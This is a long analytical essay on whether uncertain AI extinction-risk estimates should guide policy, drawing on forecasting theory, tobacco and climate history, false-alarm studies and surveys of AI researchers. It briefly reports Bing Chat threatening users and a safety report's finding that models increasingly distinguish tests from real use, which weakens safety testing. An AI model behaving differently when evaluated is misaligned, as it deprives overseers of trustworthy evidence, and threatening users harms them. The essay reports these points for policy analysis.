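In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments' use of p(doom). They accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision makers. But they argue that a government has to justify limits on freedom to the people it restricts, and that a liberal state should not impose such limits on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, where the people who would lose by it are entitled to ask how the probability used to justify it was derived.

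No past case is similar enough to extinction by AI to give us a probability for it, but a theory might. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid impact large enough to cause a global catastrophe, but they can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to estimate how large a catastrophic one would be. Nobody has such a theory for technological progress and governance. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgement, which people might accept from someone with a good enough forecasting record.

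Narayanan and Kapoor show why track records help so little in judging forecasts of very rare events. They compare a perfect forecaster, who knows the true probability of every event, with a cautious one who also knows them but never reports less than 1%. For a one-in-a-million event, the cautious forecaster is wrong by a factor of 10,000. Yet if the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, it takes on the order of 100 million forecasts to show that the perfect forecaster is better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another. This is a strong reason to doubt that a track record can separate 1% from one in a million, but a weaker reason to doubt that it can separate 1% from 20%. By their formula, a forecaster who never went below 20% would stand out after hundreds of forecasts under the more sensitive rule. Even then, skill at predicting ordinary events might not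 carry over to AI.

They also suspect that scoring rules push estimates up, because a forecaster who is unsure of the right probability scores best by reporting the mean of the possible values, while the median might be closer to what people intuitively call a belief. But the mean is the right number for a decision based on expected loss.

Molly Hickman, who works at the forecasting platform Metaculus, replied in August 2024 with *A case for nuanced risk assessment*. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on rough probabilities themselves. They say restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and they want policies that suit a range of estimates. Hickman asks how large the increase would be and which range they mean. Words such as "negligible" hide these judgements, because people interpret such words very differently.

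To show what numbers can add, she imagines one person who puts the risk at one in a million and another who puts it at 10%. After an AI-enabled cyberattack shuts down the US power grid for a day, they raise their estimates to one in a thousand and 10.2%. The difference shows that the optimist had given such an attack a 1% chance and the pessimist 80%. Her numbers for the optimist are inconsistent. Someone who sees a 1% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to one in a thousand must already put the risk at one in 100,000 or more. But nobody could have found that mistake if the optimist had only said "very unlikely".

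Hickman's real example is weaker as a reply. The Metaculus forecast for a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, less than two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still predicting that it wouldn't happen. But Narayanan and Kapoor accept that forecasting can work for geopolitics. They doubt that the skill transfers to predicting extinction, and a successful forecast about a war does not address that doubt.

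The appeal to legitimacy has a different weakness. Restricting a company limits its freedom, but allowing it to proceed may expose everyone else to a danger they never agreed to, and the belief that the danger is small is controversial too. Governments generally expect a company to show that a nuclear reactor is safe before running it. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on whoever wants to restrict freedom, which seems right if building advanced AI is like publishing software, but much less so if it is like running a reactor.

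AI Snake Oil favours policies that help on balance even if the risk is negligible. Englander's comment on it accepts that test but adds that the policies should also help if the risk is high. A measure can easily pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a reporting rule that costs almost nothing but removes only a hundredth of a 20% risk is worth having, but it still leaves a risk of 19.8%.

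### When nobody knows whether a precaution will help

Sometimes people are confident about a danger but have no idea whether a proposed remedy would reduce or increase it. Philosophers call an extreme form of this problem *cluelessness*. In a 2000 paper, James Lenman described a bandit in ancient Germany who spares a pregnant woman's life. The act seems good, but one of her distant descendants is Hitler. Small actions change who meets whom and which children are born, so people can't foresee most of the consequences of anything they do.

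Hilary Greaves replied in 2016 that in many such cases the unknown effects cancel out in expectation. Helping someone across the road might lead to the birth of a tyrant, but so might not helping, and nobody has a reason to expect one more than the other. She was more worried about cases of *complex cluelessness*, with good reasons on both sides and no evident way to weigh them. For instance, saving children's lives may change the size of the later population, which could be good or bad for other people.

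A halt to AI development looks like one of these cases. It could give alignment researchers time to catch up, but it could also drive the work into secret military projects or give a less careful country the lead. If a halt might change the risk by anything from a 25% cut to a 25% increase, and nobody can say which is more likely, neither the worst-case rule nor Bewley's gives a reason to impose one. That holds even for someone who is certain that the risk is 20%. For large interventions in world politics, uncertainty about the intervention's effect is a more serious defence of inaction than uncertainty about the risk itself.

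This defence has limited reach because it applies just as well to accelerating AI, or to Cowen's hope of prolonging American dominance. Another response is to doubt that we are clueless. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* responds to DiGiovanni's argument that people facing conflicting considerations should have imprecise beliefs, because any exact probability would be arbitrary. The reply is that not knowing how to arrive at a number doesn't settle what it would be reasonable to believe. Everyone can reasonably expect that starting a nuclear war would make the world worse, and if a philosophical argument implies otherwise, one of its premises is probably wrong.

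The nuclear example shows that people are not clueless about everything, but it is an easy case because the immediate harm is large and obvious. The effects of most AI policies are harder to predict than those of nuclear war and easier to predict than those of the bandit's choice in Lenman's example. Letting outside inspectors test a model before release has more predictable effects than a worldwide halt, though even inspections could create false confidence. Anyone who uses cluelessness to defend inaction therefore needs to apply it to one policy at a time.

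### Pascal's mugging and a 5% risk

In a story by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet in return for a fantastic reward the next day. Pascal thinks it extremely unlikely that the mugger will keep his promise. But the mugger can always promise a reward large enough to make up for the low probability, so if Pascal decides by multiplying the two, he has to hand over the wallet. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had named this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. Most people conclude that something is wrong with this calculation, though they disagree about what.

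Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar danger in arguments about AI that count all the future lives extinction would prevent, and compare them to Pascal's wager, an argument for believing in God. Their objection is fair against some arguments for AI safety, for the same reason that Weitzman's unlimited losses are a problem.

The Pascal's mugging defence doesn't work against a risk of 5%. Alexander cites that figure as the lower end of what a survey suggests the median AI researcher believes, although such answers shift with the wording of the question. People insure their houses against fires that are far less likely than that. With about eight billion people alive, a 5% chance that everyone dies means 400 million expected deaths, and a precaution that removed a quarter of the risk would save 100 million lives in expectation, without counting future people. At a probability of one in a quadrillion,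 the expected deaths among people alive today come to less than one hundred-thousandth of a person. To justify acting on a risk that small, someone would have to count astronomical numbers of future people, much as the mugger promises an astronomical reward.

A sceptic can reply that stating a 5% probability doesn't make it accurate, since the mugger could also state a probability that isn't tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor make essentially this point. They accept that a 1% risk to billions of lives would call for drastic policies, which is why they care so much whether the figure has any basis. The argument therefore depends on the evidence for the 5%. A defender of inaction who relies on Pascal's mugging is claiming that the probability is tiny, and ignorance alone cannot establish that.

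The chance that an action will prevent a catastrophe can also be small, even if the catastrophe itself is likely. One person who gives up a career to work on AI safety may have only a one-in-a-billion chance of preventing it. That person's decision somewhat resembles Pascal's wager, but a decision by the US government, which can change what every company in the country does, resembles it much less.

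### Asking for evidence before regulating

Politicians and companies more often say that policy should follow the evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects examples. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, gave this reason when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most powerful models. Martin Casado of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing computer systems. Seventeen researchers, including Narayanan, took a more careful position in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They asked for a high standard of evidence for "highly committal" policies, which resembles a high action threshold for expensive precautions.

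Casper and colleagues agree that evidence is essential, but argue that the available evidence is skewed. Companies choose what to disclose. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened its users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause. Some harms are also much easier to measure than others. And an unprecedented disaster leaves no evidence until it happens. The space shuttle Challenger exploded on its tenth mission, after nine successful ones had made engineers more relaxed about safety warnings.

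They also found that five of the seventeen researchers, including a vice president of AI research at Meta, had business affiliations that the article did not disclose. The article later gained a note that some affiliations were unlisted, but the note didn't name them. This is a reason to check the argument carefully, though it doesn't make the argument wrong. Their complaint that the article is vague is more damaging. One of its milestones is a taxonomy of AI risks, but a detailed one already existed, so it is hard to tell what would count as reaching the milestone. People who ask for more evidence should be able to say how much would be enough, because otherwise they can keep asking indefinitely.

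The most useful part of the paper is its distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which governs the procedures they follow. A ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. Casper and colleagues accept that poor scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules. But they see it as a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because many of these produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen goals for process regulation, including a register of the most powerful models, independent risk assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.

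Two objections to these rules are that they would burden developers and that they could lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to take some of the most burdensome measures on the list, and that if new information persuades a democracy to regulate further, evidence-based policy is working as intended. They go a little too far in calling the downside of a registration requirement practically negligible. Registration may be a heavier burden for a small company without lawyers than for OpenAI, and a badly chosen threshold could lead officials to watch the wrong systems. Even so, the rules are far less burdensome than a halt, and their benefit doesn't depend on anyone's p(doom). In the earlier calculation about waiting, they raise the chance of a timely warning.

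The current *International AI Safety Report*, from February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma" but does not recommend policies to resolve it. Bengio and colleagues warn that measures adopted too early may become entrenched even if they don't work. But they report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities before release. A test that finds none is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it used to be. Kapoor helped write the report and Narayanan was a senior adviser, but it does not necessarily represent the views of either.

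A United Nations scientific panel described the same dilemma in a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It warned that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act on it has passed, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Bengio also co-chairs this panel, so the two reports are not fully independent.

### Why people misread each other's probabilities

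Some of the disagreement comes from different habits in how people state probabilities. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, described two in *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* in April 2023. People who follow *inside view norms* report whatever probability their own understanding gives them. People who follow *Knightian norms* first adjust it for the chance that their understanding has gaps they cannot see. For example, someone 200 years ago trying to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023 could have considered every science they could think of and still missed computer science.

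Ngo imagines a conversation in which one person puts the risk from AI at 90%. The other asks how anybody could be so confident about something unprecedented. The first replies that they have thought about it a lot and see almost no ways to survive. The second says nobody can forecast that well, and both become frustrated without having discussed AI. Ngo says this kept happening in his own debate with Yudkowsky.

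He advises the first speaker to leave out the number and say "I see vanishingly few plausible paths by which we survive." One listener might take that to mean 10% and another 90%, but both can ask about the paths. A speaker who gives a number can add that it is an inside view and that most people would allow for more unknowns.

Ngo thinks the best format would have three parts, for example 60% that AI causes a catastrophe, 10% that it doesn't, and 30% for Knightian uncertainty. In practice, he says, people add the unknown part to whichever side they think does not bear the burden of proof. Two people with these same beliefs could therefore give different estimates. One who expects the worriers to prove their case would report a 40% chance of safety, while one who expects the developers to prove theirs would report a 90% chance of catastrophe.

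Allowing for unknowns does not always lower a risk estimate by much. As a commenter on Ngo's post pointed out, the effect depends on what risk a person would assume if their model were wrong. Suppose someone's model gives a 90% chance of catastrophe, and they think the model has a 50% chance of being right. Their overall estimate is 45.5% if they would otherwise put the risk at 1%, and 70% if they would otherwise put it at 50%.

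Ngo believes disagreements about Knightian uncertainty often make little difference to what people should do, since it is hard to prepare for something nobody can conceive of. Another commenter doubted that this applies to Cowen, who objects to more than how confident the worriers sound. Cowen thinks societies have done well by letting people press ahead with new technologies that nobody understood, and more careful wording would not change his mind.

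## The historical record: tobacco, climate and false alarms

Governments have often had to decide what to do about a suspected danger before anyone could prove it was real. Some of those who told them to wait for more evidence were protecting a product they knew was harmful. Others were honest scientists following the normal habits of their profession, and some were right that there was little to fear.

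### How cigarette companies sold doubt

In 1939 the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer, and a 1950 article in a leading medical journal confirmed the link, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*. On 14 December 1953 the heads of nearly all the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to fight the evidence with public relations, according to Trinity College's *Conspiring to Fight Science*. John W. Hill, who ran a public relations firm, persuaded them that funding science would work better than shunning it. In 1954 they set up a research committee, planning to fund studies and amplify the scientists who doubted that smoking caused disease.

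A nine-page proposal from 1969 gives the frankest description of the strategy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* traces it to the files of the cigarette company Brown & Williamson. The proposal declares that "doubt is our product" because doubt was the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. The historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway quote it in their book *Merchants of Doubt*. According to NYU's review of the book, the industry also recruited eminent scientists to spread doubt, beginning with the physicist Frederick Seitz.

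Outsiders could read such papers only in 1994, when someone leaked a few thousand of them, and the companies released millions more in 1998 under a legal settlement with 46 US states, according to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016). The papers show that the companies knew their products caused cancer and addiction, according to *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress*. This evidence of bad faith is unusually direct. Historians can compare what executives said in public with what they wrote in private, so they don't have to infer bad faith from the companies' profits.

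The tobacco companies only had to keep open the question of whether cigarettes were safe, not convince anyone that they were, as long as the public and politicians accepted that an open question needs no action. The argument from uncertainty relies on this premise without stating it.

### Demands for proof

Freudenburg, Gramling and Davidson (2008), in *Scientific Certainty Argumentation Methods (SCAMs)*, describe how an industry can block or delay regulation without making false statements. Science can't prove a claim beyond doubt, and most of its findings are matters of probability. If an industry can stop an agency from regulating until the evidence is unambiguous, it can defeat most regulations or postpone them, often for decades, while the profitable activity continues.

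This works because the action threshold can be far below the standard of proof. Suppose a precaution is worth taking when the probability of harm is above 4%, but the agency may act only when it is 95% sure. If the probability is between 4% and 95%, the agency will do nothing even though acting would be better. An opponent can also truthfully say that nobody has proved the harm.

Freudenburg and his colleagues examined controversies that other researchers had already documented, and they call their study exploratory. The study suggests that the tactic is common, but it can't show what share of all demands for proof is tactical. People also make such demands sincerely, and an agency that acted on every suspicion with a 4% chance of being right, without weighing the downsides of acting, would make many mistakes.

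### Arguments for delay that accept the science

People can also accept that a danger is real and still argue against doing much about it. *Discourses of climate delay* (Lamb, Mattioli and colleagues, 2020) sorts such arguments about climate change into twelve types in four groups.

| Group | Types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect responsibility | Individualism; "whataboutism"; the "free rider" excuse | If we cut emissions, other countries will simply increase theirs |
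| Push solutions that change little | Technological optimism; fossil fuels as part of the solution; all talk, little action; no sticks, just carrots | Electric planes are on the way |
| Emphasize the downsides | Appeals to social justice; appeals to well-being; policy perfectionism | Climate policy will cost jobs |
| Surrender | Change is impossible; doomism | It is too late to prevent the worst |

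Lamb and colleagues keep all twelve arguments separate from denial of the science. None of them depends on uncertainty about whether the planet is warming, so people could still make them if that uncertainty were removed. The same is likely true for AI. Someone who says that a pause would give China the lead is making something like the "free rider" argument, and Cowen's claim that there is no turning back resembles "change is impossible". Someone who makes either argument could still oppose a pause even if researchers somehow established that the risk was exactly 10%.

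The resemblance doesn't refute either argument. Lamb and colleagues say that the arguments often contain partial truths, that people may make them in good faith, and that they become a means of delay when they misrepresent the issue or treat action as impossible. In practice it is hard to tell when that has happened. A trade unionist who wants compensation for coal miners and an oil company that wants to keep drilling can both point to lost jobs, and people could use a label that covers both to dismiss the trade unionist unfairly.

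The list also began with the researchers' own judgement. They refined it using testimony to the Massachusetts legislature from 2013 to 2018, along with selected news and media content from four countries. They did not measure how often people use each argument or whether it changes anyone's mind.

### Explanations that need no bad faith

Scientists are trained to avoid *false positives*, which here means reporting a harm that doesn't exist. This makes *false negatives*, or missed harms, more common. Suppose a chemical has a 50% chance of being dangerous. A study has a 5% chance of reporting harm if the chemical is safe but, because the study is small, only a 30% chance if it is dangerous. If the study finds no harm, the probability that the chemical is dangerous falls only to about 42%. If a scientist correctly reports that the study found no significant effect, a minister could easily take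 this to mean that the chemical is safe.

The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* describes scientists who wait for very strong evidence before they accept that something causes harm. That rule is sensible for textbooks, where an error can mislead other researchers for years, but poor for deciding whether to take a cheap precaution. Officials have their own reasons to wait. If an agency acknowledges a danger, the public will expect it to act and may ask why it didn't act earlier, while the affected industry may accuse it of creating hysteria.

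In *Climate change prediction* (2013), Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues argue that scientists also understate alarming findings, a tendency they call "erring on the side of least drama". They compare the projections of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) with what happened. In 2001 the panel projected that sea level would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but between 1993 and 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Warming since 1990 was in the upper part of the projected range. The projections also left out the greenhouse gases that thawing permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. The panel made errors in the other direction too, and its first report, for instance, overestimated both warming and sea-level rise.

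This is fairly good evidence that the later projections were too low for some important quantities, but the evidence for the cause is weaker. Brysse and colleagues suggest that scientists value restraint and demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for an unsurprising one, and that some fear accusations of alarmism. But they acknowledge that the pattern could have other explanations, such as the climate changing faster than models based on its past behaviour predict. It is also unclear whether AI researchers share this restraint, since some of the most prominent now speak publicly of a 10% chance of extinction.

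*Status quo bias* is a preference for the current state of affairs simply because it is current. The economists William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser named it in 1988, after experiments in which people chose an option more often when it was presented as the existing arrangement. The bias could make inaction feel safer than it is, but with AI it could favour either side, depending on what a person sees as the status quo.

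People can also make an honest mistake by generalizing too far from good evidence. In his blog post *Don't Worry*, the researcher Anders Sandberg discusses a 1940 *Scientific American* article that told readers not to fear a nuclear chain reaction. In a French experiment the reaction had died out because the neutrons released by splitting atoms were moving too fast to split many others. The French team cautioned that this might be true only of their own set-up, but most scientists thought it was probably true in general. Engineers then changed the conditions, slowing the neutrons in reactors and, in bombs, using material that fast neutrons could split. Sandberg sees the same mistake in claims that AI will remain safe because current systems are unreliable.

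### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Critics of precaution cite their own historical cases, in which governments restricted something that turned out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, checked how many of these cases were genuine. Their study is a chapter in the second volume of *Late lessons from early warnings*, which the European Environment Agency published in 2013. The first volume covered only missed dangers. Its editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precaution but received none they considered suitable.

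Hansen and Tickner searched the literature and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 cases that somebody had called a false alarm, most of them in a handful of works critical of regulation. They counted a case as a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on the suspected risk and scientists later had at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the activity did not pose it. Hansen and Tickner relied on reviews by international bodies where they could, then on national reviews, and otherwise on journal articles.

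| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence was still unsettled | 32 |
| No regulator had acted | 11 |
| The critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| The precaution involved a trade-off with another risk | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

The four genuine false alarms were the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign, warning labels on the sweetener saccharin, American reluctance to allow the irradiation of food, and a 1971 decision to plant extra corn in case a crop disease returned. The critics' list was unreliable because it also included acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer and the link between second-hand smoke and lung cancer, which were all real. Critics had every reason to choose their strongest examples, so finding only four genuine false alarms weakens their case.

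The share of all precautions that are mistaken could be higher than 4 in 88, because the cases were not a random sample of everything that governments regulate, and 32 of them were still open. If half of those prove harmless, the number of false alarms will rise to 20. The definition also leaves out scares that do harm without any regulation. For example, the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism led fewer British parents to vaccinate their children, but it does not count because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine.

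A real risk can also be too small to justify what governments did about it. Hansen and Tickner mostly checked whether the dangers existed, whereas many critics objected to the consequences of avoiding them. One critic argued that America's effective halt to new nuclear reactors had left it dependent on fossil fuels. Hansen and Tickner reply that reactors were expensive, that orders had fallen before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, and that nuclear waste was a further danger. Those are good reasons to doubt that fear alone stopped the reactors, but they don't show that stopping them was worth it.

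They conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed dangers. Their study cannot support that comparison, because the agency had chosen the missed dangers separately, for its first volume, and nobody has a full count of either. They admit that the classification is partly subjective and that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

### The swine flu campaign of 1976

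In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, a US army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a respiratory infection, and one died after a forced march. The cause was a new flu virus similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Scientists had several reasons to expect it back the following winter. No new strain had ever appeared without causing a major epidemic, and two theories about the timing of flu epidemics predicted one at about that time.

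One member of the government's vaccine advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic. Others thought this would be too slow. In 1957, doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the worst outbreaks began. President Gerald Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, saying, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

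The epidemic never came. About 40 million of 200 million Americans had been vaccinated when officials suspended the campaign in December over a possible link to Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By then they had received reports of 107 cases, including six deaths. The syndrome affected roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million of the unvaccinated. More than 4,100 lawsuits followed. Together, the vaccinations and lawsuits cost about $225 million.

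Even so, Ford's decision may have been reasonable at the time. The milder pandemic of 1968 had cost the country $3.9 billion. If vaccination could prevent half of a similar loss, spending $135 million made sense as long as the probability of such a pandemic was above about 7%. At the final cost of $225 million, the threshold would have been about 11.5%, not counting the harm the vaccine did to some people. Hansen and Tickner also think the decision was far from obviously wrong, even in hindsight.

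It is harder to explain why officials did so little with new information. A British team had infected six volunteers, of whom four developed only minor symptoms, and a study of monkeys also pointed to a mild disease. The programme's scientists knew of the British results but carried on. Several scientists who met Ford before his announcement felt he had already decided. Storing the vaccine would also have been a gamble, but officials could have learned more before injecting 40 million people.

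### How far the comparison with AI goes

People who warn about AI often cite tobacco, while those who think the warnings are overblown cite past false alarms. Both can find examples that suit them because the outcomes are already known. Suppose companies deny 1,000 alleged dangers, of which 100 are real. A historian who studies only the real ones will find that the companies were wrong every time, although they were right 900 times. The tobacco case shows that an industry can sustain unfounded doubt about a danger for decades, but it is weak evidence of how often industry doubts are unfounded.

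The early evidence on tobacco and climate also differed in kind from the evidence on AI. Doctors in 1950 could count lung cancers among smokers and non-smokers, and climate scientists could measure temperature and sea level. No one can compare civilizations that built superintelligence with civilizations that didn't. The physicists who built the first atomic bombs also faced an unprecedented danger when they worried that one might ignite the atmosphere, but they had equations they could use to investigate it. Nobody has equations like that for AI. Asking for better evidence is therefore more reasonable for AI than it was for cigarettes in 1969, though that evidence may be much harder to get.

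The motives differ as well. Cigarette executives denied a danger they knew about, while the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a public statement about the risk of extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue that the risk is unknowable, are frequent critics of the AI industry, so it would be odd to treat them as its hired sceptics. (The reasons that AI researchers themselves give for not worrying are another matter, and interviews are a better guide to those than history.)

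A company with a motive to doubt a danger may still be right. But if it would call the danger unproven whether or not the danger was real, its statement is not evidence either way. The right response is to ignore the statement and look at the evidence, since treating the denial as a confession would be as much of a mistake as believing it. A statement deserves more weight if it really does go against the speaker's interests.

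That proviso also applies to people who raise alarms. In 1976 two congressmen hinted that the swine flu campaign might be a "rip-off" that would enrich vaccine makers. Climate sceptics accused scientists of exaggerating to win attention and funding, an accusation that fits badly with the low projections Brysse and colleagues found. An AI company that warns of extinction may benefit from rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow, or from the impression that its product is very powerful. Safety researchers may lose their funding if the danger turns out to be small.

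Sandberg, who studies existential risks himself, worries that people looking for signs of the disaster that most concerns them will tend to find them, even when they have no financial motive. When someone points out a flaw in an argument for a cause, its supporters often treat the critic as an enemy instead of replacing the argument, and doubters learn to keep quiet. Bad arguments can then survive for years in a community, even if all its members sincerely want to prevent a catastrophe.

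## Questionnaires: what AI researchers say about extinction risk

A small community may convince itself that a danger is real, so it makes sense to ask people outside it. In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom surveyed four groups, about 170 people in all, who on average gave advanced AI roughly a one-in-three chance of turning out bad or extremely bad for humanity. But one group had attended conferences on human-level AI and probably took the idea more seriously than most computer scientists did. Later surveys went to a much larger number of ordinary AI researchers.

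### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known series of these questionnaires. It sent similar versions in 2016, 2022 and 2023 to people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The first two rounds covered two large machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 round, the latest, added three more conferences and a journal. AI Impacts invited about 1,600 people in 2016, 4,300 in 2022 and 20,000 in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the last two rounds. It came out in a journal in October 2025, two years after the last responses.

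| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Year by which machines have an even chance of beating people at every task | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Share who want society to give AI safety research more priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

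ChatGPT came out between the last two rounds, and researchers' forecast for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier, but they did not become more worried. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%. The additional venues don't seem to explain this, because the 2023 respondents from NeurIPS and ICML had very similar opinions to the rest.

The questions about outcomes begin with an assumption. Respondents suppose that *high-level machine intelligence* will exist at some point, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Since that last category could include disasters short of extinction, AI Impacts also gave each respondent one of three more direct questions. The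 2023 answers were:

| Event | Number who answered | Median | Share who said at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence is extremely bad | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| AI advances cause this within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes this | 661 | 10% | 51% |

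The bottom row is odd because it has the highest median, even though losing control of AI is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction. The same thing happened in 2022. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* suggests that this may be an accident, since different people answered each question and the median was close to the point where answers jump from 5% to 10%. Wording may also have contributed. Either way, it would be a mistake to treat the difference between 5% and 10% as precise.

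Another survey also suggests that these medians are imprecise. In 2019 a different team asked authors from the same two conferences the question about long-run effects, and 524 of the 2,652 people invited took part. Their median for "extremely bad" was 2%, less than half the AI Impacts figure, although the people and the question were much the same.

### Optimists who expect a small chance of disaster

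Of the 2023 respondents, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. About a third of all respondents were therefore optimistic overall but saw a level of risk that would be alarming for most other technologies. Among the pessimists, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely good outcome. Almost two-thirds of all respondents gave some probability to both extremes.

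These findings are consistent. A researcher could give 65% to good outcomes, 20% to neutral ones, 10% to bad ones and 5% to extinction. She would count as an optimist in a headline about how researchers feel and, in a headline about extinction, as one of the 58% who see at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome.

For the direct question about AI causing extinction or disempowerment, the median was 5% but the mean was about 16%. To see how both can describe the same sample, suppose that 100 researchers answer as follows:

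- 25 say 1%
- 28 say 5%
- 25 say 10%
- 12 say 30%
- 10 say 80%

In this illustrative group of 100 researchers, the median estimate is 5%, the mean is just under 16%, and 47 people say at least 10%, all of which fits the real results. The ten highest estimates account for half of the mean, while the 53 estimates of 5% or less account for only about a tenth.

The mean estimate would justify a precaution with an action threshold of 10%, but the median would not. The mean is the better guide to expected loss if the ten most worried respondents deserve as much weight as everyone else. They may deserve more because they know the arguments, or less because they are prone to getting carried away by them. Grace and her colleagues found that respondents who had thought more about AI risks gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes, which fits both explanations. Only about 10% of the sample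 had thought extensively about the social impacts of smarter-than-human AI, so most of these estimates come from people who were not specialists in the question.

### The University College London survey

Critics of AI Impacts object to asking researchers for such probabilities at all. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was invited to take the 2023 survey but declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that everyone who finished the survey gave an opinion on something like extinction in two different ways, and that the four versions of the question got similar answers. This is a good reply to the suspicion that one badly worded question produced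 the 5%, but it doesn't answer the objection that all four versions prompt people to think about extinction.

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a survey by a team at University College London (UCL), avoided this by letting researchers name their own worries. The team invited 99,516 people who had posted AI papers to a large online archive between January 2020 and February 2024, and the response rate was 7.6%. After excluding incomplete questionnaires and those without consent, they analysed 4,260, from people in 92 countries. About three-quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

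One open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 replies and assigned each one up to three of 51 categories. Only 3.4% mentioned existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the impact on jobs (7.1%).

The low figure for existential risk depends partly on how the team drew the categories. Four related categories were counted separately: "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), a general category for unsafe AI (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%). One reply under "disempowerment" mentioned the "eventual disempowerment of humans" as AI systems become more capable, which is close to what AI Impacts asked about. With existential risk included, the five categories add up to 12%, though the true share would be lower because some replies fell into more than one. Existential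 risk alone ranks sixteenth on the list. Counting all five categories together would make worries of this kind about as common as malicious use, but most researchers would still have named something else.

But most researchers did not name malicious use either. No worry came close to a majority, and with answers this scattered, even a serious concern could get a small share. O'Donovan and colleagues infer that researchers tend to see AI as a "normal technology" instead of a potential superintelligence. However, 51% agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable and only 24% disagreed, which fits badly with that inference. The questionnaire did not define the term, so respondents may have had quite different things in mind. Those who thought it inevitable were also more likely to worry about existential risk or alignment (5% versus 1%).

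### Why both results can be true of the same people

A homeowner asked for her greatest worry about her house might name the leaking roof. She may also think the house has a small chance of burning down, and pay for insurance every year because of it. Her answer about the roof doesn't imply that she considers fire impossible or that she should cancel the policy.

Suppose a researcher thinks that AI is almost certain to spread misinformation and has a 5% chance of causing extinction at some point. He would write "misinformation" if UCL asked him for one worry, because it is already happening, and 5% if AI Impacts asked him for the probability of extinction. If everyone in the UCL sample had held these views and answered the same way, the share naming existential risk would have been zero.

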